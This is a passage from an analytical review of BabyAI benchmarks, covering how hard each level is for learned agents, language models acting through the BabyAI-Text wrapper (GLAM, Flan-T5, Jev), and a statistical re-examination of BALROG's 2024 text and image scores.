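| PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 2,984 ± 172 | 876 ± 104 |

The 2018 agent needed roughly 1.7 times as many demonstrations to learn PutNextLocal as GoToLocal, and 2.3 times as many episodes when it learned by trial and error. PutNextLocal demonstrations are also longer, so the agent had to copy about four times as many individual moves.

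PickupLoc takes more practice to learn than GoToLocal. Either the picking up or the location phrases in its instructions, which GoToLocal lacks, could account for the difference. The phrases are the more likely cause. In the nine-room maze, where Pickup has no location phrases, the 2018 agent succeeded in 99.0% of missions after a million demonstrations, compared with 99.4% for GoTo.

Longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong, so some of PutNext's difficulty may come from length alone. A crude model gives an idea of how much. Suppose the agent gets each move right with a fixed probability and one wrong move ruins the episode. A success rate of $p$ on GoToLocal would then imply a rate of

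$$p^{\,12.4/5.04} \approx p^{\,2.46}$$

on PutNextLocal. The table compares this prediction with the results that Hui and colleagues got from the 2018 agent:

| Demonstrations | GoToLocal | PutNextLocal, predicted from length | PutNextLocal, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 72.5% | 45% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 | 79.9% | 58% | 39.1% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 89% | 80.8% |
| 100,000 | 97.8% | 95% | 93.9% |

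With 5,000 demonstrations, the agent achieved only half of what length would predict. With 100,000, it fell short by about one point. This suggests that the relation between the two objects takes many examples to learn but causes little trouble afterwards. The model is unrealistic in that an agent can often recover from a wrong move. It also ignores that a PutNextLocal demonstration contains more moves to learn from, which should have helped the agent on that level.

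Having to read the instruction also makes a level harder to learn. The bot needs between 5.0 and 5.8 moves on average on GoToRedBallGrey, GoToRedBall and GoToLocal, so all three require about the same amount of walking. The 2018 agent needed 21,000 episodes of trial and error to learn GoToRedBallGrey, where all the distractors are grey. It needed 273,000 for GoToRedBall, where they can be any colour, and 1.3 million for GoToLocal, where it had to read the instruction.

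Whether walking or relating objects is harder depends on the agent. The 2018 agent, using the same small network for both levels, needed 1.6 million episodes to learn GoTo, which has nine rooms, and nearly 3.0 million to learn PutNextLocal, which has one. The 2020 agent needed about 0.8 million for GoTo and 0.9 million for PutNextLocal, a gap well within the variation between runs. Much of the improvement on PutNextLocal came from adding shortcuts around the FiLM layers, which cut the number of episodes from about 2.2 million to 1.0 million. On GoToLocal, the number rose slightly, from 0.38 million to 0.44 million. Hui and colleagues kept the shortcuts because of the improvement on PutNextLocal alone.

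In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) found that PutNext was the hardest of five BabyAI task families for the language model they tested.

### Sequences

After a million demonstrations per level, the trained agents still failed mostly on levels with several clauses or unmentioned locked doors. Hui and colleagues report the following success rates for the nine-room levels, each over 512 missions:

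| Level | Mean demonstration length | 2018 agent | 2020 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 31.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GoTo | 56.8 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Pickup | 57.8 | 99.0% | 100% |
| GoToObjMaze | 70.8 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Unlock | 81.6 | 98.4% | 100% |
| PutNext | 89.9 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Synth | 50.4 | 97.3% | 100% |
| SynthLoc | 47.9 | 97.9% | 100% |
| GoToSeq | 72.7 | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| SynthSeq | 81.8 | 87.7% | 93.9% |
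| GoToImpUnlock | 110 | 87.2% | 84.0% |

GoToSeq is the cleanest test of sequences because it adds only the sequence to what GoTo requires. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Seq* describes missions of up to four "go to" clauses, with no locked rooms, no location phrases and nothing to move out of the way. The 2020 agent completed all 512 GoTo missions but failed 17 of the 512 GoToSeq missions.

Mission length does not explain the 2018 agent's lower success rate on GoToSeq. The bot takes an average of 71 moves to find the only object in GoToObjMaze and 73 to complete a GoToSeq mission, yet the agent succeeded in 99.9% of GoToObjMaze missions and 95.4% of GoToSeq missions. It also succeeded in 98.8% of PutNext missions, which are longer still. The number of clauses does not fully explain the gap either. If the agent had completed each clause as reliably as a whole GoTo mission, it would have succeeded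 in about 97.6% of four-clause missions, and in more of those with fewer clauses.

These missions differ because a finished "go to" leaves no trace. After the agent picks up a key, the key is in its hand, and after it opens a door, the door is open, but after it goes to a ball, the room looks the same as before. The agent has to keep track of which clauses it has completed because it can't work this out from what it sees. The two-part tasks in *Intelligent Go-Explore* are easier in this respect. They have the form "pick up A, then go to B" or "go to B after you pick up A", so an agent that is holding A knows it is on the second part.

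The agent must also complete the clauses of a sequence in the right order, because the early verifier checks them one at a time. If the agent faces the second target before reaching the first, this does not count, and it has to come back later. It cannot rely on word order, because "after you" puts the later task first in the sentence.

With two articles, six colours and three object types, a single "go to" clause has 36 forms. GoToSeq allows one or two clauses on each side of "then", which makes (36 + 36²)², or about 1.8 million, possible instructions. A million demonstrations cannot cover them all, so the agent has to combine clauses that it has mostly seen in other sentences.

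Sequences lower scores more when their clauses are varied. Synth mixes the "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put next" families, SynthLoc adds location phrases, and SynthSeq adds sequences as well. Location phrases made no measurable difference to the 2018 agent's final score (97.3% without them and 97.9% with them), but sequences lowered it to 87.7%. As PickupLoc suggests, location phrases may well take many examples to learn, but after a million demonstrations the agent had learned them and still could not follow sequences reliably.

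### Locked doors that the instruction leaves out

In Unlock, the instruction names the door, so the agent knows from the first step that it may need a key. In GoToImpUnlock, the instruction is only to go to an object, which may be in a locked room. The 2020 agent completed every Unlock mission but only 84.0% of the GoToImpUnlock missions, its lowest score on any level, including BossLevel.

An agent in GoToImpUnlock cannot see that its target is behind the locked door. It can only infer this by searching the other rooms and remembering which ones it has searched and what was in them. It then has to find the right key, possibly in a room it has already left, and carry it back to the door before it can resume the original task.

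The demonstrations show the learner only the bot's moves, not its stack of goals. For example, the bot may turn away from the unexplored part of the maze to go back for a key it passed 40 moves ago. These demonstrations are also the longest of all, averaging 110 moves with a standard deviation of 82, so the learner has to connect events that are far apart.

Some of the 82 GoToImpUnlock missions that the 2020 agent failed may have been impossible. *LLM-BabyBench* drops this level and two others because of impossible missions. Near-perfect scores on Unlock and PutNext show that such missions were rare in the 2020 tests of those levels, but GoToImpUnlock has no such score, so the share of its failures that were impossible missions is unknown.

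## BabyAI-Text and language models as the acting agent

The BabyAI agents of 2018 and 2020 had to learn English from scratch. Language models have already been trained on English, but they need the grid described in text. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) built a text wrapper called BabyAI-Text and trained a language model to act in it. Researchers still use the wrapper in 2026, and BALROG's BabyAI tasks rely on it.

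### From grid to sentences

BabyAI-Text leaves the rooms, rules, instructions and rewards as they are and changes only what the agent receives. The simulator produces the usual partial view, and the wrapper writes one sentence for each thing in it. Keys, balls, boxes and walls get "You see a" plus an object and a location. Doors get the same with "open" or "closed" added, and "You carry a" covers whatever the agent is holding. The location counts steps from the agent, as in "You see a green key 1 step right and 2 steps forward". An object "1 step forward" is therefore directly ahead, close enough to pick up. Empty cells and anything outside the view go unmentioned. (Carta and colleagues describe the view as 6 by 6 cells, although BabyAI's usual view is 7 by 7.)

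The agent answers with one of six text commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. These are all of BabyAI's actions except "done".

As with other text wrappers, the agent no longer has to recognise objects, only to match their names to the goal. What remains is geometry. Suppose an object is $f$ steps forward and $r$ steps to the right, with $r$ negative for objects on the left. Each move changes its description in a fixed way:

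| Command | New position of the object |
|---|---|
| go forward (path clear) | $(f-1,\; r)$ |
| turn right | $(r,\; -f)$ |
| turn left | $(-r,\; f)$ |

In one of Carta and colleagues' sample prompts, a green ball starts 3 steps forward. After "go forward" it is 2 steps forward, and after "turn right" it is 2 steps left. A purple key that was 1 step left and 1 step forward would now be behind the agent, so it would no longer appear in the text and the agent would have to remember it. The prompt helps a little by including the two previous observations and the two actions between them.

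The wrapper also never reports that an action failed. If the agent walks into a box, it gets the same sentences again and has to infer from the repetition that it did not move.

Describing BabyAI's observations in text makes the task easier only for an agent that already knows some English. Carta and colleagues trained two networks of about a million parameters each to reach a red ball in an otherwise empty room. One received BabyAI's numerical code, and the other, a text-game agent called DRRN, received sentences. The network given the numerical code learned faster, even though DRRN's learning algorithm should have needed less data. The researchers' explanation is that the numerical code already lays the objects out in space, while a network reading sentences must first learn what "2 steps left" means.

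Carta and colleagues kept five types of mission: "go to", "pick up", "put next to", "open" with a locked door, and a two-part type that combines picking up one object with going to another. The success conditions are the same as in BabyAI, described in the previous section. Every mission takes place in one room with eight distractors, so there is no maze, and the agent searches mostly by turning around.

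### Choosing an action by the probability of its words

Carta and colleagues call their training method GLAM, for "Grounded Language Models". At each step, the software gives the model a prompt with the six commands, the goal and the recent observations. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the software asks it how probable the words of each command would be as a continuation of the prompt. For a command $a$ made of the tokens (words or parts of words) $w_0, w_1, \dots$ and a prompt $p$, this is

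$$P_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid p) = \prod_j P_{\text{LLM}}(w_j \mid p, w_{<j}),$$

where $w_{<j}$ stands for the tokens of the command that come before $w_j$. The software then normalises over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of commands, so that their probabilities add up to 1:

$$P(a \mid p) = \frac{e^{\log P_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid p)}}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} e^{\log P_{\text{LLM}}(a' \mid p)}}.$$

This is a softmax over log-probabilities. Since $e^{\log x} = x$, it amounts to dividing each command's probability by the total for all six. The numbers in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token:

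| Command | First word | Second word | Product | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 33% |
| turn right | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 27% |
| go forward | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 27% |
| pick up | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 10% |
| drop | 0.010 | | 0.010 | 2% |
| toggle | 0.005 | | 0.005 | 1% |

The products add up to 0.45. The other 0.55 is the probability of text that is not a command. Normalising discards it, so the model can never give an invalid answer. The agent then draws a command at random, using the probabilities in the last column. In this example it would go forward about a quarter of the time.

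The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every command separately. Carta and colleagues ran 32 episodes in parallel, which meant 192 evaluations for each step. They considered reducing the computation by replacing the model's word outputs with a new layer that has one output per action. In a test on "go to" missions, a pretrained model with such a layer needed about 250,000 steps before it overtook networks without pretraining. They suspect that the model's last layer encodes information in a form suited to predicting words, and that the new layer had to learn to use it.

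The last stage is reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). An extra output on the model, the value head, estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose the agent goes forward on step 5 of a "go to" mission and completes the mission on step 10 out of a possible 64. The reward is $1 - 0.9 \times 10/64 \approx 0.86$, which Carta and colleagues multiply by 20 to get 17.2. Discounted by 0.99 for each of the five steps in between, it is worth 16.3 at the time of the move. If the value head had predicted 9, the move turned out better than expected, and the update makes "go forward" more probable in that situation. In each round of updates, PPO gives the model no incentive to raise the probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, here from 27% to 32%. The agent takes 1,280 steps between rounds, and the updates adjust the whole model.

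### What Flan-T5 learned in 2023

Carta and colleagues applied GLAM to Flan-T5, an open model with 780 million parameters that had already been trained to follow written instructions. The results are dated because the model is tiny by today's standards, but the experiments separate the abilities a language model has before the task from those it learns during it.

They trained four copies for 1.5 million steps on a random mixture of the five types of mission. For comparison, they also trained three agents without a pretrained language model:

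| Agent | Success rate during training |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5 with GLAM | 80% after 250,000 steps, 90% after about 600,000 |
| Flan-T5's architecture, keeping only its pretrained word embeddings | under 20% after 1.5 million |
| DRRN, reading the sentences | under 20% after 1.5 million |
| The 2018 BabyAI agent, reading the numerical code | almost 40% after 1.5 million |

Pretraining helped the agent learn much faster, but it did not enable the model to play on its own. Before any training in BabyAI-Text, Flan-T5 completed 11% of test missions, while an agent choosing commands at random completed 15%.

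The trained model scored 89% on 1,000 test missions, but its success varied widely between missions. It had mastered "go to" and "pick up" and improved on "put next to", but it had no reliable strategy for locked doors. In a separate test, it completed 22% of the two-part missions phrased with "then" and 17% of those phrased with "after", which name the actions in reverse order. With a score of 22% on one of the five mission types, an equally weighted average could be at most about 84%. The 89% is higher because Carta and colleagues average over completed episodes, and short, easy missions finish more often.

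They also tracked the model's probabilities on a fixed set of prompts during training. In one prompt, the agent carries a blue ball that it must put next to a red box "2 steps forward". The cell in front of the agent is free, so the right command is "drop". At the end of training, the model still gave almost equal probability to "drop" and "go forward". It had trouble learning that "1 step forward" means "right in front of you", which it needs for both "pick up" and "put next to" tasks.

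Some other experiments used only the "go to" task:

- Adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think", for a total of nine, did not slow Flan-T5 down but did slow the other agents. The model seems to have ruled out irrelevant commands early on.
- Increasing the number of distractors from 4 to 16 lowered Flan-T5's success rate by 14% and the 2018 agent's by 38%.
- Swapping the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right" hurt at the start, but the model then learned about as fast as before.
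- A version of Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters learned much more slowly and reached a lower success rate.

### New words, new tasks and imitation

Carta and colleagues then changed the test without any further training. Each score is an average over two training runs, with 1,000 episodes each:

| Test | Trained Flan-T5 | Random commands |
|---|---|---|
| Same missions as in training | 89% | 15% |
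| Ordinary nouns that BabyAI lacks ("chair" for "key") | 87% | 15% |
| Invented words ("faze dax" for "red key") | 88% | 15% |
| "Pick up A, then pick up B" and the version with "after" | 12% | 5% |
| Synonyms for the commands ("move ahead" for "go forward") | 12% | 15% |
| "Go to" missions entirely in French | 2% | 30% |

Carta and colleagues mention a 13% drop for invented words in their discussion, which does not fit the 88% in their results table. According to the table, the new names did not hurt performance. This is expected if the agent matches words, because "faze dax" appears in both the goal and the observation. The result suggests that the model had learned to use the locations, whatever the object was called, but it is weak evidence about whether the model connects "key" with anything.

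When the command names were replaced with synonyms, however, the model did no better than an agent acting at random, although it had called the pairs synonymous when asked directly. GLAM raises the probability of particular words, and "move ahead" is a different string from "go forward". The French test translated the commands along with everything else. When only the commands were in French, the model completed 15% of the "go to" missions, still only half the random agent's 30%.

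The low score on picking up two objects in sequence is hard to interpret because the model had never mastered the two-part missions in training. It would have had to combine skills it had only partly learned.

For the comparison with imitation learning, Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5 with GLAM on "go to" missions alone for 400,000 steps. They then trained fresh copies of Flan-T5 to imitate 400,000 recorded moves, taken either from the GLAM agent or from BabyAI's scripted bot:

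| Training | "Go to" | "Go to" with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| GLAM | 82% | 74% |
| Imitating the GLAM agent | 69% | 70% |
| Imitating the bot | 73% | 63% |

Carta and colleagues see this as evidence that a model learns more by acting and seeing the consequences than by copying. The imitators may have been undertrained, though, because they went through the recorded moves only once. At about five moves per mission, the bot's 400,000 moves amount to roughly 75,000 demonstrations. With 50,000 demonstrations, the small 2018 agent reached 95.3% on GoToLocal, a similar one-room task with numerical input. More passes over the data, or different training settings, might have closed the gap.

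A later project, *Incentivizing both Grounding and Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained agents based on Meta's LLaMA with PPO in BabyAI-Text and encouraged them to reason in writing before acting. This made their decisions easier to interpret but did not reduce the training they needed.

### Jev on 250 missions

Researchers have since used BabyAI-Text to test Jev, a model that takes a description of a situation and one or more questions with fixed possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of generating text. TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. The company's founder announced it as a "System One" model, after the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation (Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the term "decision model" and recommends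 Jev for classification tasks such as spam detection.

Jev does well at small decisions of this sort. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, compared it with Laya, an open-weight model of the same type, on 11 kinds of decision that agent software has to make, such as which tool to call. Jev was significantly more accurate on nine of them.

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested whether a model like Jev can also make a long series of decisions. Their BabyAI-Text test used Carta and colleagues' original code and prompt, with 50 missions for each of the five mission types and a limit of 64 or 128 steps. At every step, Jev got a multiple-choice question with the six commands as options, and the software carried out the most probable one.

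Two open-weight language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, attempted the same missions. Each command was assigned a letter, and the software compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters. This resembles GLAM's action scoring, but it uses one letter in place of the command's words and involves no training on the task. Neither model could write out its reasoning first.

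| Mission type | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Bot's mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | 50% | 48% | 18% | 5.3 |
| Pick up | 26% | 14% | 6% | 6.7 |
| Pick up, then go to | 18% | 16% | 0% | 12.2 |
| Open | 8% | 6% | 0% | 16.1 |
| Put next to | 2% | 0% | 0% | 11.4 |
| All 250 missions | 20.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 10.3 |

Jev completed 52 missions and Qwen 42, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev's 2% on "put next to" is one mission out of 50. Even the "go to" scores are modest, since random commands completed 30% of such missions in Carta and colleagues' tests, and Gemma scored below that.

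### Walking into the same obstacle

A model can do worse than chance at "go to" by getting stuck, because an agent that moves at random keeps moving. Jev chose "go forward" on 64% of its steps. The scripted bot would have chosen it 6% of the time from the same positions. After the first step of a mission, 96% of Jev's forward moves ran into an object or a wall and changed nothing.

Jev did much better on its first moves, choosing the same command as the bot 52% of the time, about three times the rate expected from picking randomly among six commands. From the seventh step on, it matched the bot 7% of the time. Some missions have more than one good move, so agreement with the bot understates the quality of Jev's choices, but this cannot explain such a large drop.

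The set-up explains why the loops never ended. The prompt holds three observations and two actions. Once the agent has walked into a wall a few times, all three observations are identical and both actions are "go forward", so the next prompt is the same as the last. The software always takes the most probable command, so the same prompt gets the same answer until the step limit. Deußer and colleagues stored Jev's answers and reused them for identical prompts, and only 2,497 of the 21,764 steps needed a new answer.

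Choosing commands at random according to their probabilities, as GLAM does in training, would have broken many of these loops, because when Jev disagreed with the bot, it gave its preferred command an average probability of only 0.55. Deußer and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how many more missions Jev would have completed, since an agent that escapes from a wall may still go the wrong way.

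The loops also help explain the gap between "go to" and "pick up". A "go to" mission ends as soon as the agent faces the target. In a "pick up" mission, the agent has to recognise that "1 step forward" means it should stop walking, which is where Flan-T5 had trouble. If it keeps walking, it bumps into the object and the loop begins. "Open" and "put next to" missions need several such changes of command, and the agent can get stuck at each one.

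The prompt may be partly at fault. Carta and colleagues wrote it for models that would learn what the commands do during training, so it names the commands without explaining them. Deußer and colleagues therefore repeated the 250 missions with BALROG's instructions added, including the tip not to repeat an action that changes nothing.

| | Original prompt | With BALROG's instructions |
|---|---|---|
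| All missions | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Go to | 50% | 50% |
| Pick up | 26% | 44% |
| Pick up, then go to | 18% | 28% |
| Open | 8% | 2% |
| Put next to | 2% | 4% |
| Share of commands that were turns | 7% | 28% |
| Forward moves that hit an obstacle | 96% | 94% |

Jev completed 24 missions with the instructions that it failed without them, and 12 without the instructions that it failed with them. If the instructions had no effect, a difference this large would come up by chance about 6.5% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. With the instructions, Jev turned four times as often, but it still nearly always hit something when it moved forward.

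Qwen and Gemma had the same problem with the original prompt. Their observations stayed the same on 87% and 95% of steps.

### Why Jev's score says little about frontier models

Jev's developer built it for speed and low cost, and Deußer and colleagues' main run of 250 missions cost seven cents. Jev has to choose each command in a single pass, without written reasoning. Its Blackjack results in the same study are consistent with this limit. It made the optimal choice in 90% of its decisions there, where the cards on the table contain all the information it needs. In BabyAI-Text, it has to compare observations over time to notice that its last move achieved nothing.

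Deußer and colleagues tested no proprietary generative models such as Claude or GPT, and they expect that Qwen and Gemma would have done better if allowed to reason. The three scores are for models that answer immediately, with a short history and no practice. In 2024, GPT-4o, a much older general-purpose model, scored three times Jev's rate with the same instructions on the same types of mission in BALROG's text-only test. GPT-4o also replied with only a command name, so the lack of written reasoning cannot fully explain Jev's failures. BALROG's longer history may have helped, or GPT-4o may have been better at keeping track of its position.

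## BabyAI in BALROG, with text and with images

GPT-4o's score in the previous section comes from BALROG, a suite of six games for testing language models that Paglieri and colleagues released in 2024. BabyAI is the easiest of the six. The others are TextWorld (text adventures), Crafter (a simplified Minecraft), Baba Is AI (puzzles in which the player changes the rules), and the dungeon games MiniHack and NetHack.

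### The protocol

BALROG takes five tasks from the BabyAI level MixedTrainLocal. Documentation for a version of the software, hosted on Mintlify, lists their names in the code as `goto`, `pickup`, `open`, `putnext` and `pick_up_seq_go_to`. They match the five mission types in Carta and colleagues' experiments. The Hugging Face download page for one of the group's trained models, *llm_mtrl_nbr_env_32_Flan_T5large_6-actions*, names the same level.

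None of the five tasks requires the agent to leave the room it starts in. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a room with 6 by 6 cells of floor for every task except `open`, which it leaves out because that task needs a different configuration of the environment. This is presumably because a door has to lead somewhere. But an `open` mission ends as soon as the door is open, and Carta and colleagues also describe it as a one-room mission. BALROG therefore has none of the long searches that made up most of the walking in BabyAI's nine-room levels.

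The model plays with BabyAI-Text's six primitive actions and gives one command per reply, so a mission that takes 12 moves takes 12 replies. It can't use a command like "go to the red ball" that would make the software do the walking.

The prompt keeps the last 16 observations. The scripted bot needs about 10 moves for an average mission of this kind, so the prompt holds the whole episode if the model wastes few moves. The model still has to update the positions in older observations itself, because each position is relative to where the agent stood at the time.

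The long history also makes it harder for an agent to get stuck. By default, BALROG's *Evaluation* sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. Jev's prompt held only three observations and soon stopped changing, so Jev walked into walls until the step limit. When an agent in BALROG is stuck at a wall, its prompt keeps changing for about 16 steps and contains a growing list of identical failures that the model can respond to.

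When a model gives an invalid reply, the software makes a default move, which uses up a step but does not end the episode. GLAM and the Jev test made invalid commands impossible. A BALROG score therefore partly measures whether a model can stick to a format, which mattered more for the small models of 2024 than it does now.

Each BabyAI episode scores 100 if the agent completes the mission and 0 if it does not, so the average score is the success rate. An agent that picks up the right object but never reaches the second one scores 0. Crafter, TextWorld and NetHack give partial credit.

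Paglieri and colleagues distinguish the model from the prompting method. Their leaderboard accepts new models, which by default play without examples or training on the games, and new "agentic strategies" for existing models, such as planning before acting. Participants may also change the history length. Two BabyAI scores for the same model can therefore come from quite different agents.

### Why test language models on games

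Paglieri and colleagues built BALROG because most tests of language-model agents at the time involved a few dozen rounds of interaction at most, while many real tasks take far more. Games can run for thousands of rounds, and their simulators are light enough to run many copies at once. Paglieri and colleagues passed over the Minecraft platforms MineDojo and MineRL because they need much more computation. Even with a light simulator, the model still has to read its prompt at every step, and the team could afford to run OpenAI's o1-preview only on NetHack. A recording of a single NetHack game can exceed 700,000 tokens.

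All six games also generate a new instance for each episode, so a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data, as it may have with a fixed set of quiz questions. This is a strong argument for BabyAI, where there are more than $5 \times 10^{16}$ ways to place eight different objects, chosen from 18 colour-object pairs, in a room of 36 cells. But the rules are the same every time, and BabyAI's code and the papers about it are public. A model's training data may well have covered how doors and keys work in BabyAI, even if it didn't include the room the model is tested on.

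Scoring in BabyAI is automatic because the simulator checks whether the agent has completed the mission. Scoring is less simple in NetHack, where the game's own points reflect a player's progress badly, so Paglieri and colleagues had to design a new measure.

The games also have a known difficulty for people, at least roughly:

| Game | Turns to complete | Time for a person to master it |
|---|---|---|
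| BabyAI | about 10 | seconds |
| TextWorld | about 100 | minutes |
| Crafter | about 1,000 | hours |
| Baba Is AI | about 100 | hours |
| MiniHack | about 100 | hours |
| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 | years |

These figures are orders of magnitude and don't measure how often people succeed, but they help put the scores in context. In 2024, the best text-only model failed more than a fifth of the missions in a game that a person learns in seconds.

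The table also shows that BabyAI missions are as short as those in the tests Paglieri and colleagues wanted to improve on, so their argument about long interactions does not apply to BabyAI. They mark it as testing only navigation and exploration, not long-term planning, managing resources or working out unknown rules. They included it because earlier research had used it so much, and they expected it to be relatively easy.

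BALROG's most interesting argument for testing with games is that models can fail to act on what they know. Asked in a separate conversation, the models could explain that rotten food can kill a NetHack player and that leaving the dungeon on the first level ends the game. While playing, they often made both mistakes, which a written exam on NetHack would not have shown. Similarly, in BabyAI-Text, Flan-T5 called "move ahead" a synonym of "go forward" but could not act on it.

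### The scores of 2024

Paglieri and colleagues ran seven vision-language models on BabyAI in two ways, once with the text description alone and once with a picture of the current state added. These are historical figures for models that newer ones have long since overtaken:

| Model | Text only | Text and image | Change | Size of the change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 ± 6.6 | 82.0 ± 5.4 | +14.0 | 1.6 |
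| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 ± 4.4 | 58.4 ± 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 ± 6.4 | 66.0 ± 6.7 | −6.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0 ± 7.1 | 43.2 ± 4.4 | −6.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 ± 4.5 | 38.0 ± 4.3 | −12.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 ± 3.7 | 62.0 ± 4.3 | −15.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 ± 7.1 | 18.0 ± 5.4 | −32.0 | 3.6 |

Among the text-only models, Llama 3.2 1B completed 8% of missions and the 3B version 20%. Carta and colleagues' random agent completed 15% of the same types of mission, so the two smallest models did about as well as chance, assuming similar step limits.

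The last column divides the change by its standard error, which combines the errors of both scores. For GPT-4o, this is

$$\frac{77.6 - 62.0}{\sqrt{3.73^2 + 4.34^2}} = \frac{15.6}{5.72} \approx 2.7.$$

If the image had no effect, a gap as large as 2.7 standard errors would occur less than 1% of the time, so adding the image almost certainly made GPT-4o worse.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain is less certain. It gained 14 points, nearly as many as GPT-4o lost, but the standard error of that gain is 8.5 points. A gap of 1.6 standard errors comes up by chance about one time in ten, so one such result among seven models would not be surprising.

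### Fewer episodes than the text implies

The errors for Sonnet are larger because it played fewer episodes. Paglieri and colleagues write that they computed the errors from 25 episodes for each of the five tasks, which makes 125. The printed errors allow a check. Rearranging the formula for the standard error $s$ of a success rate $p$ gives the number of episodes:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}.$$

For GPT-4o's text score, this is $0.776 \times 0.224 / 0.0373^2 \approx 125$, as expected. For Sonnet's, it is $0.68 \times 0.32 / 0.066^2 \approx 50$. Both of Sonnet's scores, both scores for each Llama 3.2 model in the table, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's text score are each based on about 50 episodes. Fifty episodes would be ten per task, the default in the version of BALROG that Mintlify documents.

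If Sonnet had played 125 episodes in each mode with the same success rates, its gain would have been 2.6 standard errors, about as strong statistically as GPT-4o's loss. About 75 episodes per mode would have been enough for a gain of two standard errors.

With images added, GPT-4o's score fell by 15.6 points and Sonnet's rose by 14.0. The difference between these effects is 29.6 points, or 2.9 times its standard error of 10.3. The evidence that the two models responded differently to images is therefore stronger than the evidence that images helped Sonnet.

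GPT-4o's 62.0% and GPT-4o mini's 38.0% are impossible with exactly 125 episodes scored 0 or 100. For GPT-4o, 77 successes would give 61.6% and 78 would give 62.4%. Some episodes may have been missing or counted differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded in 73 of 125 episodes both with and without images. Even if the images made no difference, the scores would match exactly only about once in 20 times, so this could be a coincidence or the same run entered twice.

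### What an added image can show

In the image mode, models received the image in addition to the text, so these scores do not test vision alone. Both modes included descriptions such as "a blue box 3 steps right". A model could have ignored the image and scored as well as it did with text alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is consistent with that. Testing whether a model can play BabyAI by sight would require removing the text, or at least the part that names the objects and their positions.

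GPT-4o had the same information as before and did worse when the picture was added, so the picture must have interfered with its use of the text. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the added input confused the models. They also note that vision-language models learn mostly from captioned natural photographs, and learn to describe pictures rather than act on them. BabyAI's images are drawings of a grid with small triangles and circles, which look little like those photographs.

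They tested one version of this explanation in Crafter by redrawing the game with Minecraft's 3D graphics, which the models should know well from the internet. They expected this to help, but six of the seven models scored lower with the new pictures than with the original flat tiles. Sonnet fell from 37.3% to 25.5%. An unfamiliar drawing style is therefore not enough to explain the trouble, at least in that game.

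A gain is harder to interpret. Paglieri and colleagues think that Sonnet may have benefited from its training in operating computers, where a model has to combine text with screenshots to act. The picture may also have shown Sonnet the layout directly, so that it no longer had to work out where things were from phrases such as "2 steps right and 1 step forward". A less interesting possibility is that the picture contained more information than the text. Paglieri and colleagues describe it as an image of the environment's current state. If it showed the whole room and not only the cells in the agent's view, it would have revealed objects behind the agent, which the text-only agent would have had to turn round to find.

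Paglieri and colleagues included only the current picture because processing images is expensive, and they acknowledge that this may have held some models back.

Across the BALROG games that can be played with either text or images, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well in both modes, averaging about 25.2% with text and 25.8% with images. Its text average over all games is lower, at 21.0%, because it includes TextWorld, a text-only game on which Gemini scored 0% because Google's software flagged the game as unsafe and blocked the Gemini models.

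### Two sets of scores for Llama 3.2 90B

BALROG's documentation, *Baby AI*, reports that Llama 3.2 90B scored 55.2% with text and 28.2% with text and image, while the paper reports 72.0% and 66.0%. The image scores are 4.8 standard errors apart, so chance cannot account for the difference.

The documentation does not explain the difference, but comparing the two sets of scores narrows it down:

| Model and mode | Documentation | Paper |
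|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, text | 55.2 ± 4.5 | 72.0 ± 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, text and image | 28.2 ± 4.0 | 66.0 ± 6.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, text | 32.8 ± 4.2 | 50.0 ± 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, text and image | 10.4 ± 2.7 | 18.0 ± 5.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | 25.6 ± 3.9 | 50.0 ± 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | the same | the same |

The formula above implies that every score in the documentation comes from about 125 episodes, and that every score in the paper that differs from the documentation comes from about 50. The models with differing scores were probably run again with ten episodes per task and their old scores replaced.

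The documentation looks like an earlier version, and the paper seems to have kept some of its text. Both contain the same sentence reporting that BabyAI performance fell for all models except Gemini 1.5 Pro when they received images. This fits neither set of scores, because Sonnet improved in the paper and Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 25.6% to 43.2% in the documentation. The statement about 25 episodes per task also appears in both, but it fits all the errors in the documentation and only some of those in the paper.

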